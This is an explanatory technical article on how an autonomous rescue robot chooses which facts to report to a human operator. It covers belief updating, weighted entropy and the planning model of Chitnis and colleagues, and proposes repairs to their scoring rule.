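# When a robot should tell its human teammate what it has seen

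## A robot that sees what its human teammate cannot

Robots that work with people often go where their human teammates cannot follow or see, such as a collapsed building, a cave, a burnt-out chemical plant, or just the next room. The robot then learns things that its teammate has no other way of learning. Only a few of these matter to the person, and every report takes at least a moment of the person's attention. Research on human-robot teams treats the choice of what to report, and when, as a problem of decision-making under uncertainty, using tools from probability theory, information theory and planning theory.

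In a simple example, an earthquake has damaged a building, and neighbours say one person is still inside, in one of four ground-floor rooms. An operator waits outside with a radio and a medical team while a robot goes in alone. The robot steers itself, has a camera and a lamp, and can send short messages, but the operator gets no video and cannot see inside.

In *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) introduce their version of the problem with a similar scene, in which an operator manages several search-and-rescue robots and wants to hear about a victim but probably not about every pile of rubble. They deliberately leave out the video feed because a person would struggle to pick out the important findings from several continuous streams.

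Real deployments come close to this. Two weeks after a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, an explosive gas turned up in a damaged reactor. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a ground robot went in to open a valve while everyone else stayed about 200 metres away. In the summer of 2026, a university team steered snake-shaped robots through earthquake-wrecked buildings in Venezuela. The team found no survivors, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* reports that confirming no one was inside a site helped the crews and comforted families. In both cases people drove the robot and watched through its camera, so it never had to choose what to report, as it would if it steered itself with nobody watching.

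### What to do, whether to speak, what to say

At each moment, the robot in the building has to decide what to do, whether to speak and, if so, which fact to send. Suppose it has just searched room 3 and found no one. It can go on to another room or drive back towards the door, where the radio works better. It can also keep quiet, or send "no one is in room 3" or "the corridor ceiling has come down". If the radio is slow, there may be time for only one of these messages.

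Even in this toy case, the number of possible plans grows quickly. Suppose the robot has five possible movements (to any of the four rooms, or back to the door) and nine possible messages (that the person is or is not in a particular room, for each of the four rooms, plus silence). That makes 45 combinations at each step, and about 3 × 10¹⁶ sequences over ten steps. Planning the movements first and the messages afterwards makes the search smaller, but it may miss better plans.

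The messages considered here are declarative, meaning that each states that something is or is not the case. "The person is in room 2" is declarative information. "Send the medics to the north door" is a command, "Is this shape a person?" is a question, and "I am going to room 4 next" is a statement of intent. A command replaces the operator's judgement with the robot's, whereas a fact leaves the operator free to use it for purposes the robot has no information about. A robot asks a question to get information from the operator. *FlyKites* (2025), which describes ground robots exploring with poor communications, gives examples of when a robot needs human help, such as when a passage is too tight to drive through unaided or when the robot cannot identify a target. A statement of intent tells the operator what the robot will do, mainly so that the operator is not surprised.

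To an operator who is about to send a medic into room 3, "no one is in room 3" works much like an order to stop. Experimenters can still separate facts from other kinds of message. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had language models control a robot and a simulated human doing household tasks. In some runs the pair exchanged the positions and states of objects whenever they shared a room, but they could never exchange intentions, plans or messages about the task. Exchanging these facts cut the number of simulation steps by up to 25%, with little change in how often the pair succeeded. Facts alone can evidently speed up a team, at least when the exchange is instant and free of error, as it was in this simulation.

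The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran an underground search contest for teams of robots, the Subterranean Challenge, that rewarded little besides declarative reports. Under the rules in DARPA's *SubT*, a report scored a point if it named the right type of object, such as a backpack or a manikin representing a survivor, and placed it within five metres of its true location.

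### Beliefs, and how evidence changes them

The robot does not know where the person is, so it maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. At the start it has no reason to favour any of the four rooms, so each gets a probability of 1/4. If it searches room 3 thoroughly and finds no one, the probability for that room drops to 0 and the other three rise to 1/3 each.

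The general rule is Bayes' theorem. For a person who stays put, it reads

$$b'(s) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\, b(s)}{P(o)},$$

where $b(s)$ is the old probability of state $s$, $o$ is the new observation, $P(o \mid s)$ is the chance of that observation if $s$ is the true state, and $P(o)$ is its overall chance, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Now let smoke fill room 3, so that the camera would miss a person there one time in five. Seeing no one then has a probability of 0.2 if the person is in room 3 and 1 otherwise. The overall chance of seeing no one is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Room 3 keeps a probability of 0.05/0.8, or about 6%, and each of the others rises to about 31%. The robot has learned something, though less than before, and an honest report would be "probably no one in room 3".

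Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into information theory, measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s).$$

States with zero probability add nothing to the sum. With four equally likely rooms, the entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right room. It is about 1.58 bits with three rooms, 1 bit with two, and 0 when the room is known. The smoky search of room 3 lowers the entropy only from 2 bits to about 1.82.

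Good evidence usually lowers entropy, but it can also raise it. If the operator had been 85% sure of room 1 and had given each of the other three rooms 5%, the entropy would have been about 0.85 bits. Learning that room 1 was empty would have left three equally likely rooms and raised the entropy to 1.58 bits. The report would have corrected a serious mistake but left the operator more uncertain. Any rule that rewards a robot for reducing entropy has to account for such cases. Entropy also doesn't depend on what the information is about, so a bit about the victim counts the same as a bit about the rubble. Weighted entropy, which Chitnis and colleagues use, is meant to fix this second problem.

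### Two beliefs

The operator also has a belief, which soon differs from the robot's. The table shows both beliefs over a short search, assuming that the camera is perfect and the operator accepts whatever the robot reports.

| What happens | Robot's belief (rooms 1, 2, 3, 4) | Robot's entropy | Operator's belief (rooms 1, 2, 3, 4) | Operator's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 bits |
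| Room 3 is empty; the robot says nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Room 1 is empty; the robot reports it | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 bit | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
| The person is in room 2; the robot reports it | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 bits |

Chitnis and colleagues work through a similar example, in which four types of object might be at a single location. The robot again doesn't report one finding, and its belief diverges from the human's until the robot identifies the object and reports it.

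In the last row, the robot's uncertainty falls by 1 bit and the operator's by 1.58 bits. If the robot had said nothing about room 1, the same final message would have reduced the operator's uncertainty by 2 bits. Sending "no one is in room 1" a second time would not reduce it at all. A report's effect on the operator's uncertainty therefore depends on what the operator already believed. A robot that tracked only its own belief could not calculate this effect, and would tend to report whatever was new to itself.

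If the robot stays silent, the operator may also end up wrong, which is worse than being unsure. For example, if the robot clears the rubble from a blocked corridor and does not mention it, the operator will remain confident that the corridor is impassable. Szlatincsán and colleagues describe the same problem in household tasks, where one partner's beliefs become outdated when the other changes things out of view.

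### One decision-maker or two

A belief describes the world but does not choose anything. The standard model for choosing is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the robot, the observations it may receive, the probabilities that connect these, and a reward, which is a number for how good each step is. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how things got there.) The robot needs a policy $\pi$, a rule that turns everything it has observed so far into its next action, and the best policy is the one that achieves

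$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

the highest expected total of rewards $R$ over time, where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$ and $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the states before and after it. The robot need not store its whole history, because its current belief sums up all that the history reveals about the state. Some actions earn their keep only through that belief. Looking into room 4 moves no rubble, but it improves the choice of what to do next.

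This model doesn't naturally account for messages to the operator. The robot is the only decision-maker, its reward depends on what it does to the world, and sending a message doesn't change the rooms. One remedy is to score the robot's reports separately, as Chitnis and colleagues do. The other is to include the operator in the model as someone who also acts.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined a model of the latter sort, the decentralised POMDP or Dec-POMDP. Each member of the team receives its own observations and chooses its own actions, and all of them share one reward. For a robot $r$ and a human $h$ the aim is

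$$\max_{\pi_r,\,\pi_h}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a^r_t, a^h_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where each policy may use only what its owner has observed. In the damaged building, the operator decides whether the medics wait at the north door or the south door. The team does well if they are at the right one when the robot reaches the person, and the operator has to pick a door without having seen a single room. The price of this realism is a planning problem far harder than the robot's own.

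The basic Dec-POMDP doesn't let teammates send explicit messages. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) point out in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* that teammates can still communicate implicitly, when one acts and the other observes the result. If the robot pushes rubble out through the north door, the operator can infer that the north corridor is open. Theorists have extended the model to include explicit messages. One version, which Al-Husseini and colleagues credit to Goldman and Zilberstein, adds a set of possible messages and a penalty for sending them. Other versions allow for channels that delay messages, garble them or work only intermittently.

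### What a report uses up

Such a model represents the penalty for sending a message as a single number in the same units as the task reward, but in the field that number stands for several quite different things.

One drawback of reporting is the time it takes the robot. If the radio fails deep inside the building, the robot has to drive back to report, and it can't search while it does. The robots in *FlyKites* alternate between exploring, meeting to pass on data, returning to the operator and standing as relays. In one scene, one robot explores while two others only carry its video out and the operator's commands in, so two-thirds of the team's labour goes into communication.

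The radio link also limits what a robot can report. At the German plant, brick walls reinforced with steel weakened the signal badly. The operators needed two radio relays on nearby roofs to reach the robot, and Lichtenfeld and colleagues report that even then the link carried only basic video and control signals. The crew had planned to fly a drone indoors for a second view of the valve but gave up because its signal could not get through. A sentence such as "the valve is open" needs far less capacity than video, which is a good reason to send facts, but a link that keeps dropping out limits short messages too. DARPA limited them by rule, giving each team a fixed number of reports to discourage false alarms.

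The human teammate's attention is also limited. For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026), Zhou, Twardy and colleagues held focus groups with eight police officers in Virginia about searches for missing people. A search commander already has to divide officers among several theories of where the missing person went, keep track of every group and revise the plan as reports arrive. The officers saw ways robots could lighten that load, but Zhou and colleagues also note, from earlier research, that the effort of monitoring several robots often offsets the efficiency they bring. Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose team competed in DARPA's challenge, said that monitoring the status of five robots is already too much for one supervisor, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications.

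### Four positions

Researchers have answered the robot's question in four main ways. Chitnis and colleagues put the task first: the robot acts as well as it can and, without giving up any of that, reports what the person cares about. Work on decentralised planning treats a message as one more action, to be taken when the team's expected gain exceeds the message cost. A more human-centred approach starts from the operator's attention and has the robot interrupt only when a fact justifies it. The newest approach hands the choice to a language model, which reads a description of the situation and decides what to say. (The models that Szlatincsán and colleagues tested chose only the actions; the exchange of facts ran automatically.)

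These positions differ on what makes a fact worth sending. Suppose the operator has already committed the medics to the north door and would not move them regardless of new information. "No one is in room 4" still helps the operator narrow down where the person is, but it doesn't change any decision. The message therefore has some value if improving the operator's beliefs is enough, but none if it has to change a decision.

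The two approaches also differ on whether a robot should give up search time to report. Suppose the radio works only at the door, three minutes' drive from where the robot is searching. A robot that ranks the search strictly above reporting will not make the trip if it slows the search, however much the operator wants the news. A robot that weighs the two together might go if the medics would otherwise lose ten minutes at the wrong end of the building.

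They also differ in how much the robot must know about what the operator believes. In the table above, the operator heard, understood and believed every report. A real operator listening to two radios may have missed the report about room 1, or may have heard from a neighbour an hour ago that the person never used room 4.

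## Acting first and reporting second: a planning model

Chitnis and colleagues rank the task strictly above reporting, so their robot never takes a longer route or looks into an extra room just to have more to report.

Acting first and reporting second is easy to defend in a rescue. A trapped person may die if the robot arrives a minute late, whereas telling the operator a minute late that a corridor has collapsed usually does little harm. Most reports needn't delay the robot at all, since it can transmit while it drives.

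The ranking also means that the robot doesn't have to measure the value of its reports and the value of its work on a single scale, which is easy to get badly wrong. In the paper's worked example, the same finding is worth about 1.8 points under one scoring rule and about 35 under another. In the same tests, the robot loses 1 point for each move. If the robot added up the points, it would go one square out of its way for the finding under the first rule and 34 squares under the second. With a strict ranking, the operator can choose either rule, or completely misjudge what is important, and the worst that can happen is a dull or missing report. This helps a robot that has to learn the operator's preferences by trial and error.

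Planning movements first and messages second also takes less computation. Over ten steps in the four-room building, the robot has about ten million sequences to compare when choosing its movements, and choosing the messages adds about 3.5 billion. The total is roughly a ten-millionth of the number it would have to compare if it planned both together.

### Two beliefs and two choices

The state of the planning problem consists of the robot's belief $b_R$ and the operator's belief $b_H$, both over the same possible states of the building. At each step the robot chooses an action and either sends a fact or stays silent. The action changes $b_R$ through what the robot then observes, and the message changes $b_H$. This is a belief MDP, a planning problem whose states are beliefs.

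A planner can use $b_H$ in this way only if the robot knows it. Chitnis and colleagues therefore assume that the robot knows what the operator believed at the start, that it knows how each report changes that belief, and that nothing else changes it. The robot can then calculate what the operator believes at any moment from the messages it has sent. The third assumption fails if, for example, a neighbour tells the operator that room 4 is a storeroom.

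They add that the assumptions are easy to relax, since the robot could ask about some of the operator's beliefs and treat the rest as another hidden part of the world. This would work in principle, but the model would lose much of its convenience, because their practical planner relies on knowing exactly which belief each message will produce.

### How the operator takes in an uncertain report

The robot is often unsure of a fact, so it sends the fact together with its own probability that the fact is true. Bayes' theorem in its usual form starts from an observation that has definitely happened, and "room 3 is probably empty" isn't one. Chitnis and colleagues therefore use a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. The operator adopts the robot's probability for the fact $i$ and rescales everything else in proportion:

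$$b_H'(s)=\begin{cases} b_H(s)\,\dfrac{b_R(i)}{b_H(i)} & \text{if } i \text{ is true in state } s,\\[8pt] b_H(s)\,\dfrac{1-b_R(i)}{1-b_H(i)} & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

After searching room 3 through smoke, the robot gives that room a probability of 1/16 and tells the operator, who had given every room 1/4. The operator lowers room 3 to 1/16 and raises each of the others to 1/4 × (15/16)/(3/4) = 5/16, or about 31%. The operator now has the same belief as the robot without knowing about the smoke.

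Rescaling in proportion makes sense only if the report bears on nothing except the fact itself. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* calls this condition Rigidity, which means that what a person learns changes the probability of the fact but not the beliefs conditional on it. Rigidity fails if the robot thinks room 1 is unlikely because it heard knocking from room 2. When it reports "probably not in room 1", the operator raises the probabilities of rooms 2, 3 and 4 by the same factor and learns nothing about the knocking.

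Jeffrey's rule also makes the operator replace their own probability with the robot's. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) compares it with a rule of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and suggests that Jeffrey's is for correcting a belief and Pearl's for improving one. The rules give different results when the operator has evidence that the robot lacks. Suppose the operator has heard knocking from room 3 and is 90% sure someone is there, while the robot, which started with equal probabilities for all the rooms, reports 1/16 after looking through the smoke. By Jeffrey's rule the operator drops to about 6%, ignoring the knocking. By Pearl's rule the operator would weigh the knocking against the strength of the robot's evidence, which comes from a camera that misses one person in five, and would still give room 3 about 64%. Jeffrey's rule therefore suits an operator who knows nothing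 relevant that the robot doesn't. That may well describe someone outside a collapsed building with no video, but not someone who has been talking to the residents.

The order of uncertain reports also matters, as *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) shows for Jeffrey's rule in general. Suppose the operator starts with equal probabilities for the rooms, and the robot reports a probability of 50% for room 1 and 40% for room 2. The operator ends with 50% for room 1 if that report came last, but 36% if it came first. To reconstruct the operator's belief, the robot therefore needs to know both which facts it sent and in what order.

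The model also allows for changes since the last report by shifting a small probability ε from every state to others before each update. This gives a small probability to possibilities that the operator had put at exactly zero, which Jeffrey's rule alone cannot raise.

### Scoring the news

To represent what the operator cares about, the model uses weighted entropy, which the mathematician Silviu Guiaşu analysed in 1971. Each possibility $s$ has a weight $w_s$ of zero or more, and

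$$S_w(b) = -\sum_s w_s\, b(s)\ln b(s).$$

The logarithms are natural, so one bit is about 0.69. With every weight equal to 1, this is ordinary entropy. Unequal weights make entropy "context-dependent" (Kelbert, Stuhl and Suhov, 2017, *Weighted entropy*). For example, an object may be a victim, a piece of furniture or rubble. If all the weight is on the victim, the weighted entropy is zero once the operator knows that the object isn't a victim, even if the operator can't tell furniture from rubble. If all the weight is on furniture and rubble instead, the same news leaves the weighted entropy high, because the operator is interested in which of the two it is and still doesn't know.

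Ordinary entropy is the average amount of information gained by learning the answer, but Chitnis and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted version can't be interpreted this way. It also lacks what Aggarwal and Picard, in *Functional Equations and Information Measures with Preference*, call the branching property. With ordinary entropy, one can first ask whether the object is a person and then, if not, what sort of debris it is. The total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the first question plus the average uncertainty of the second. With fixed weights, this sum generally doesn't equal the total.

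The operator's score for a report is a function $f$ of how far it lowers the weighted entropy:

$$R_H = f\big(S_w(b_H) - S_w(b_H')\big).$$

The difference in brackets is the gain. The operator chooses the weights and $f$, which can include a threshold so that the robot loses points for reports with too small a gain. The list of possibilities has to be finite, because entropy stops measuring uncertainty when the quantities are continuous. For a real building, the operator could divide the floor into zones, and the robot would have to know the division. When the belief covers many objects or places, the model adds up their entropies as though they were independent. This overstates the uncertainty when they are connected. For example, if only one person is missing, finding them in room 1 rules out every other room.

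The robot's objective is lexicographic. If $x$ is the expected total task reward of a plan and $y$ is the expected total of the operator's scores, then

$$(x_1, y_1) > (x_2, y_2) \quad\text{if } x_1 > x_2, \text{ or if } x_1 = x_2 \text{ and } y_1 > y_2.$$

No gain in $y$ can make up for any loss of $x$, however small, so reports affect the choice only between plans that are equally good for the mission.

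### Why the robot can plan its actions first

Chitnis and colleagues give a two-stage algorithm. The first stage ignores the operator and solves the robot's own problem, which yields a policy for acting, $\pi_{\text{act}}$. The second stage keeps that policy fixed and finds the best fact to send for each pair of beliefs. Their Theorem 1 states that the result is optimal for the whole problem.

The operator never touches the building and sending a fact takes no time, so messages cannot change the task reward. The robot can therefore maximize $x$ without considering messages, and then maximize $y$.

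If the operator could act, the robot couldn't settle its actions before its reports, because its best action would depend on what it had said. Suppose the medics would come in through the north corridor and start clearing rubble from room 2 if the robot told them the corridor was open. The robot's best next move after sending that message might be to go on to room 4, but without the message it should clear room 2 itself.

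Planners for shared tasks include this complication. The robot in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) compares what its partner might do given the partner's beliefs with what the partner might do given the robot's beliefs, and speaks when the two differ. In one case the partner isn't sure whether there is salt in the pot, and the robot clears up the doubt. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) also allows for a human who anticipates the robot's progress, acts on a false belief or asks a question. The theorem is simple because it leaves all of this out. It fits an operator who is only listening, or whose decisions don't affect the robot's part of the work.

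### What happens when two routes tie

Even with a passive operator, the proof has a gap. It selects, from all the policies that are best for the task, the one with the highest score from the operator. But the algorithm's first stage returns just one policy, and nothing in that stage favours a policy that gives the robot more to report.

Suppose the robot has to reach room 4, and the west and east corridors are equally quick and equally safe. The west corridor passes a gas valve that has no bearing on the search. The operator thinks the valve is equally likely to be open or shut and has given both possibilities a weight of 10, so reporting its position would gain 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. Under the lexicographic objective, the robot should therefore go west. But the first stage has no reason to prefer west and may send the robot east, in which case the best the second stage can do is have it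 report nothing.

So the theorem holds when there is only one best way to act, or when all the best ways give the robot equally good things to report. Ties are common on a grid, where a robot that needs to go two squares east and two squares north has six shortest routes. Many of these ties don't affect the theorem, because the robot would see the same things on each route.

There is a straightforward repair. The first stage should keep every action that is among the best, instead of picking one:

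$$\mathcal{A}^*(b_R) = \big\{a : Q(b_R,a) = \max_{a'} Q(b_R,a')\big\},$$

where $Q(b_R,a)$ is the expected total task reward from doing $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The second stage then chooses an action from this set along with the fact to send. (This works where every move has a cost, as in the paper's tests; otherwise the robot might drive in circles for free.) The choice of action has to depend on both beliefs. If the operator already knows about the valve, the robot has no reason to prefer the west corridor.

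The repair makes the second stage harder, because the robot's route is no longer fixed when it plans its messages. It may also make little difference outside a simulation, because two real corridors rarely take exactly the same time. Under a strict ranking, the robot takes the quicker one even if the operator would learn far more from the other.

### A planner that assumes the likeliest outcome

Exact planning is still too slow for most purposes. A policy has to cover everything the robot might observe, and ten yes-or-no observations produce 1,024 branches, each with its own best series of reports. Chitnis and colleagues therefore use an approximation.

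The robot begins by assuming that the most likely outcome will happen every time. For example, if someone is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, the robot assumes that it will find no one in the first room it searches. This turns the branching policy into a single list of actions. It also lets the robot predict what it will believe after each step, and therefore what it could truthfully report.

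Next, the robot builds a graph. Each node is a belief the operator might hold at a particular step, and each arrow leaving it represents either a fact the robot could send at that step or silence. The arrow leads to the belief that Jeffrey's rule produces, and its length is the operator's score for the message. Every path through the graph is a complete reporting plan, and the longest path is the plan with the highest total score. Because arrows only run forward in time, standard methods can find the longest path without trying every one. The robot then sends the reports while it carries out the actions. As soon as something happens that it hadn't assumed, such as finding the person in the first room, it plans again from its new beliefs.

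The graph is small when there are four equally likely rooms and the facts about them are certain. If we ignore staleness, the operator's belief depends only on which rooms are still possible, and there are 15 such combinations. The graph grows quickly with more rooms, more objects and uncertain facts. Chitnis and colleagues report that planning time rises exponentially with the size of the environment, from about 6 seconds on a four-by-four grid to about 24 on a six-by-six one with five objects. They use rules of thumb to avoid building the whole graph.

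They say the method isn't optimal, though it often works well. One weakness is that a robot that assumes the most likely outcome will assume it will still be working at the next step, unless a breakdown is more likely than not. So it may put off a report and break down before sending it.

### Four types of object

The paper's worked example has one location, which holds an object of type T1, T2, T3 or T4. The robot and the operator both start with a probability of 1/4 for each. The operator's weights are 10, 5, 1 and 1, so the weighted entropy at the start is

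$$(10+5+1+1)\times\tfrac14\ln 4 \approx 5.89.$$

The robot can test for one type at a time. It loses 10 points for a report with a gain below 1 and gets 0.001 points for staying silent. Any other report scores the logarithm of its gain in one version and the square of its gain in the other.

The first test shows that the object isn't a T3. If the robot reported this, the operator's probability for each of the other three types would rise to 1/3, and the weighted entropy would be (10 + 5 + 1) × ⅓ ln 3 ≈ 5.86. The gain is only 0.03, so the robot doesn't report it. The second test rules out T1. Reporting that would leave the operator with T2, T3 and T4 at 1/3 each and a weighted entropy of (5 + 1 + 1) × ⅓ ln 3 ≈ 2.56, for a gain of 3.3. The third test shows that the object is a T2. Reporting that would reduce the weighted entropy to zero, a gain of 2.6 if the operator has already heard about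 T1 and 5.9 if not.

| Test result | Robot with logarithmic f | Score | Robot with squared f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not T3 | silent | 0.001 | silent | 0.001 |
| Not T1 | reports "not T1" (gain 3.3) | 1.20 | silent | 0.001 |
| It is T2 | reports "T2" (gain 2.6) | 0.94 | reports "T2" (gain 5.9) | 34.7 |

The first robot earns about 2.14 by sending two reports, against 1.77 for a single report at the end. The second robot would earn about 11.1 + 6.6 = 17.6 from two reports, roughly half of what it gets by waiting, because squaring always rewards one large gain more than the same total split into smaller gains. The logarithmic rule suits an operator who plans during the search and can use partial information, while the squared rule suits one who wants rare, complete messages. If the robot breaks down after the second test, the first robot's operator at least knows that there is no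 T1, while the second robot's operator has heard nothing.

Chitnis and colleagues explain the difference by saying that an $f$ that grows more slowly than the gain rewards splitting. For the logarithm this is only true of big news. Two gains $a$ and $b$ score more separately than together when $\ln a + \ln b > \ln(a+b)$, which is the same as

$$(a-1)(b-1) > 1.$$

In the example, the left side is about 3.6. With two gains of 1.5 it would be 0.25, and the logarithmic robot would hold the news for a single report, as the squared one does. A square root would better suit an operator who wants to hear small news promptly, because it always favours separate reports.

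With the simplest choice, $f$ equal to the gain, the robot in this example waits. The gains add up to 5.9 however it divides them, so the operator's score gives it no reason to hurry, and the 0.001 for silence is enough to make it wait. Chitnis and colleagues, however, describe this choice as making the robot send the highest-scoring fact at every step.

The example also contains a tie that the theorem does not account for. All four types are equally likely, so the robot needs an average of 2.25 tests in any order. If the run ends when the robot identifies the object, and the logarithmic rule applies, testing for T1 first earns an average of about 2.05 from the operator, while testing for T3 and then T4 earns about 1.77. The first stage of the algorithm cannot favor the better order.

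The order would hardly matter if the robot could send one more message, say while picking the object up, because of a drawback in the logarithmic rule, which can reward a robot for holding back an answer it already has. A robot that identified a T3 on its first test would earn 1.77 by naming it at once, but 2.14 by sending "not T1" first and naming it a step later.

### When important news scores badly

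Some important reports never get sent. The following example and its numbers are original to this report, not taken from Chitnis and colleagues. A robot sees a shape under a fallen beam. The operator thinks the probability is 0.1 that it is a person, 0.2 that it is furniture and 0.7 that it is rubble, and has given these weights of 10, 1 and 1. The robot then gets a better view and rules out rubble. This raises the chance that the shape is a person from one in ten to one in three, a change that almost any operator would want to know about.

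Before the report, the weighted entropy is

$$10(0.1)\ln\tfrac{1}{0.1} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{1}{0.2} + 0.7\ln\tfrac{1}{0.7} \approx 2.87.$$

Afterwards the probabilities are 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and it is

$$10\left(\tfrac13\right)\ln 3 + \tfrac23\ln\tfrac32 \approx 3.93.$$

The gain is −1.06, which is below the threshold, so the robot would lose 10 points by reporting. No later report could make up for that loss under any of the paper's three versions of $f$, so the robot stays silent. If it had confirmed that the shape was rubble, reporting that would have had a gain of 2.87.

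Ordinary entropy falls in this case, from 0.80 to 0.64, so the problem comes from the weights. The term for the person is $10\,p\ln(1/p)$, which grows until $p$ reaches $1/e$, about 37%, and then shrinks. News that makes an unlikely victim more likely therefore adds to the weighted entropy, which reduces the measured gain from that news. The reduction is larger when the operator gives victims more weight. The same effect occurs on a smaller scale in the paper's own example. Chitnis and colleagues attribute the tiny gain from "not T3" to T3's low weight. Removing T3 cuts the weighted entropy by 0.35, but the other types then become more likely and add back 0.31, mostly from T1.

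### Repairing the score

Lowering the threshold would not help, because the gain is negative. If the score counted any change in weighted entropy, up or down, the robot would send the report about the beam. It would still miss a report that reverses the operator's belief. For example, the operator might assign a probability of 80% to room 1 and 20% to room 2, and the robot's report might swap the two figures. With equal weights, the entropy stays the same, so the report scores zero even though it corrects a serious mistake.

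A better repair relies on the fact that weighted entropy never rises on average. By the operator's own estimate, the robot's second look had a 70% chance of confirming rubble, which would lower the weighted entropy from 2.87 to zero, and a 30% chance of ruling it out, which would raise it to 3.93. The average is 1.18, well below the starting value. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) considers measures of uncertainty that are concave (the graph bends downwards, like an arch) and zero when the answer is certain. Weighted entropy meets both conditions. A particular piece of news can raise such a measure, but its average over all the possible news is never higher than its starting value.

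They also show how to score a single piece of news so that the score is never negative and its average still equals the average fall in uncertainty. For a measure $H$, an old belief $q$ and a new belief $p$, the score is

$$d(p,q) = H(q) - H(p) + \nabla H(q)\cdot(p-q),$$

where $\nabla H(q)$ is the slope of $H$ at $q$. Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence. It is the height of a straight line that touches the arch at the old belief, read off at the new belief, minus the height of the arch there. The line never runs below the arch, so the score can't be negative. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) arrives at the same family of measures from the value of a signal to somebody who has a decision to make.

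Putting weighted entropy into the formula gives

$$D = \sum_s w_s\left[b_H'(s)\ln\frac{b_H'(s)}{b_H(s)} - b_H'(s) + b_H(s)\right].$$

Ruling out rubble now scores 2.72, and confirming it scores 1.26. Weighted 30% and 70%, the two scores average 1.69, which is also the average fall in weighted entropy (2.87 − 1.18). The report that makes a victim more likely scores higher, as it should. In the example with four types, "not T3" scores 0.45, "not T1" scores 2.59 and the final "T2" scores 2.83. With a threshold of 1, both robots would send the same reports as before.

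The repair works best when no further function $f$ is applied to $D$. Frankel and Kamenica consider a seller who can reveal a finding now or later and whose payment depends on how far the finding moves the buyer's belief. The payment is never negative, and is zero if the belief doesn't move. They prove that the seller never has a reason to delay if, and only if, the payment belongs to the same family of measures as $D$. A logarithm or a square of $D$ generally falls outside that family. This isn't a problem for an operator who wants complete messages and doesn't mind waiting, since the square is meant to make the robot wait.

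Their result covers a seller who withholds a whole finding, but not one who reveals it in parts. A robot that already knows the object is a T3 would score 4.64 under $D$ by saying so, but 5.02 by sending "not T1" first. To prevent this, the operator would have to require the robot to send the most complete fact it has, or lower its score for each message.

Another replacement for the entropy score is a measure of how far the operator's belief is from the robot's. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, use such a measure for a robot that explains its plan. The robot mentions the actions that most reduce the cross-entropy between its actual plan and goal and the person's estimate of them, which is high when the person thinks the truth unlikely. In their experiments, people could work out the robot's goal much sooner than when it described its plan in order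 or in reverse. Under this measure, the report about the beam would score 1.20, because it brings the operator's belief into line with the robot's.

The measure doesn't account for what the operator cares about, though, and multiplying its terms by the weights brings back the earlier problem in another form. With weights of 10, 1 and 1, a report that lowered the chance of a victim from 50% to 25% would score −1.43, so the robot would not send it. The extra terms in $D$, $-b_H'(s) + b_H(s)$, correct this, and the same report scores 0.82.

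## Learning which facts a person wants to hear

To score a report, the robot needs a weight for every possibility and a rule $f$ that turns gains into points. Few operators could write these down. An operator who cares more about victims than furniture may not know whether the ratio is three to one or ten to one, or whether a logarithm or a square better describes their taste for small reports. Chitnis and colleagues therefore have the robot start with a guess and improve it as it works, using the operator's scores for its messages.

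### From scores to preferences

After each message or silence, the robot receives a score, which may include random noise. It stores the score along with the operator's belief before and after. It then draws a random batch of 100 stored examples, predicts a score for each, and adjusts its estimate to reduce the average squared error. That error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean score, so the noise averages out if there are enough scores. After each run, the robot uses its latest estimate to plan the next one.

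The estimate is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. For each possibility $s$, its input is the change in one term of the entropy:

$$x_s = b_H'(s)\ln b_H'(s) - b_H(s)\ln b_H(s).$$

The fall in weighted entropy is $\sum_s w_s x_s$, so the operator's true score is $f\big(\sum_s w_s x_s\big)$, and the network has to learn both the weighted sum and the curve $f$. The scores don't determine a unique pair, because doubling every weight and stretching $f$ to match would produce the same scores. This doesn't affect planning, which needs only the scores. But it would be harder for an operator to check what the robot had learned, because the network has about 5,600 adjustable numbers, while four types of object need only four weights.

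The input can also obscure a change in belief. The term $p \ln p$ has the same value at 1/4 as at 1/2, so if a report doubles the chance of a victim from 25% to 50%, the victim's entry is zero, and the change reaches the network only through the other entries. Feeding in the beliefs from before and after the report directly would fix this, though the robot would probably need more scores to learn from.

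### Why the robot has to send dull facts

Suppose the robot's first guess gives gas valves no weight. It will never report a valve, so it will never get a score for one and won't find out that the operator is worried about an explosion. If it instead gives rubble too much weight, it will report some rubble, get a poor score and correct its guess. Because a guess that is too low can last forever, the robot has to send some facts that it expects to score badly.

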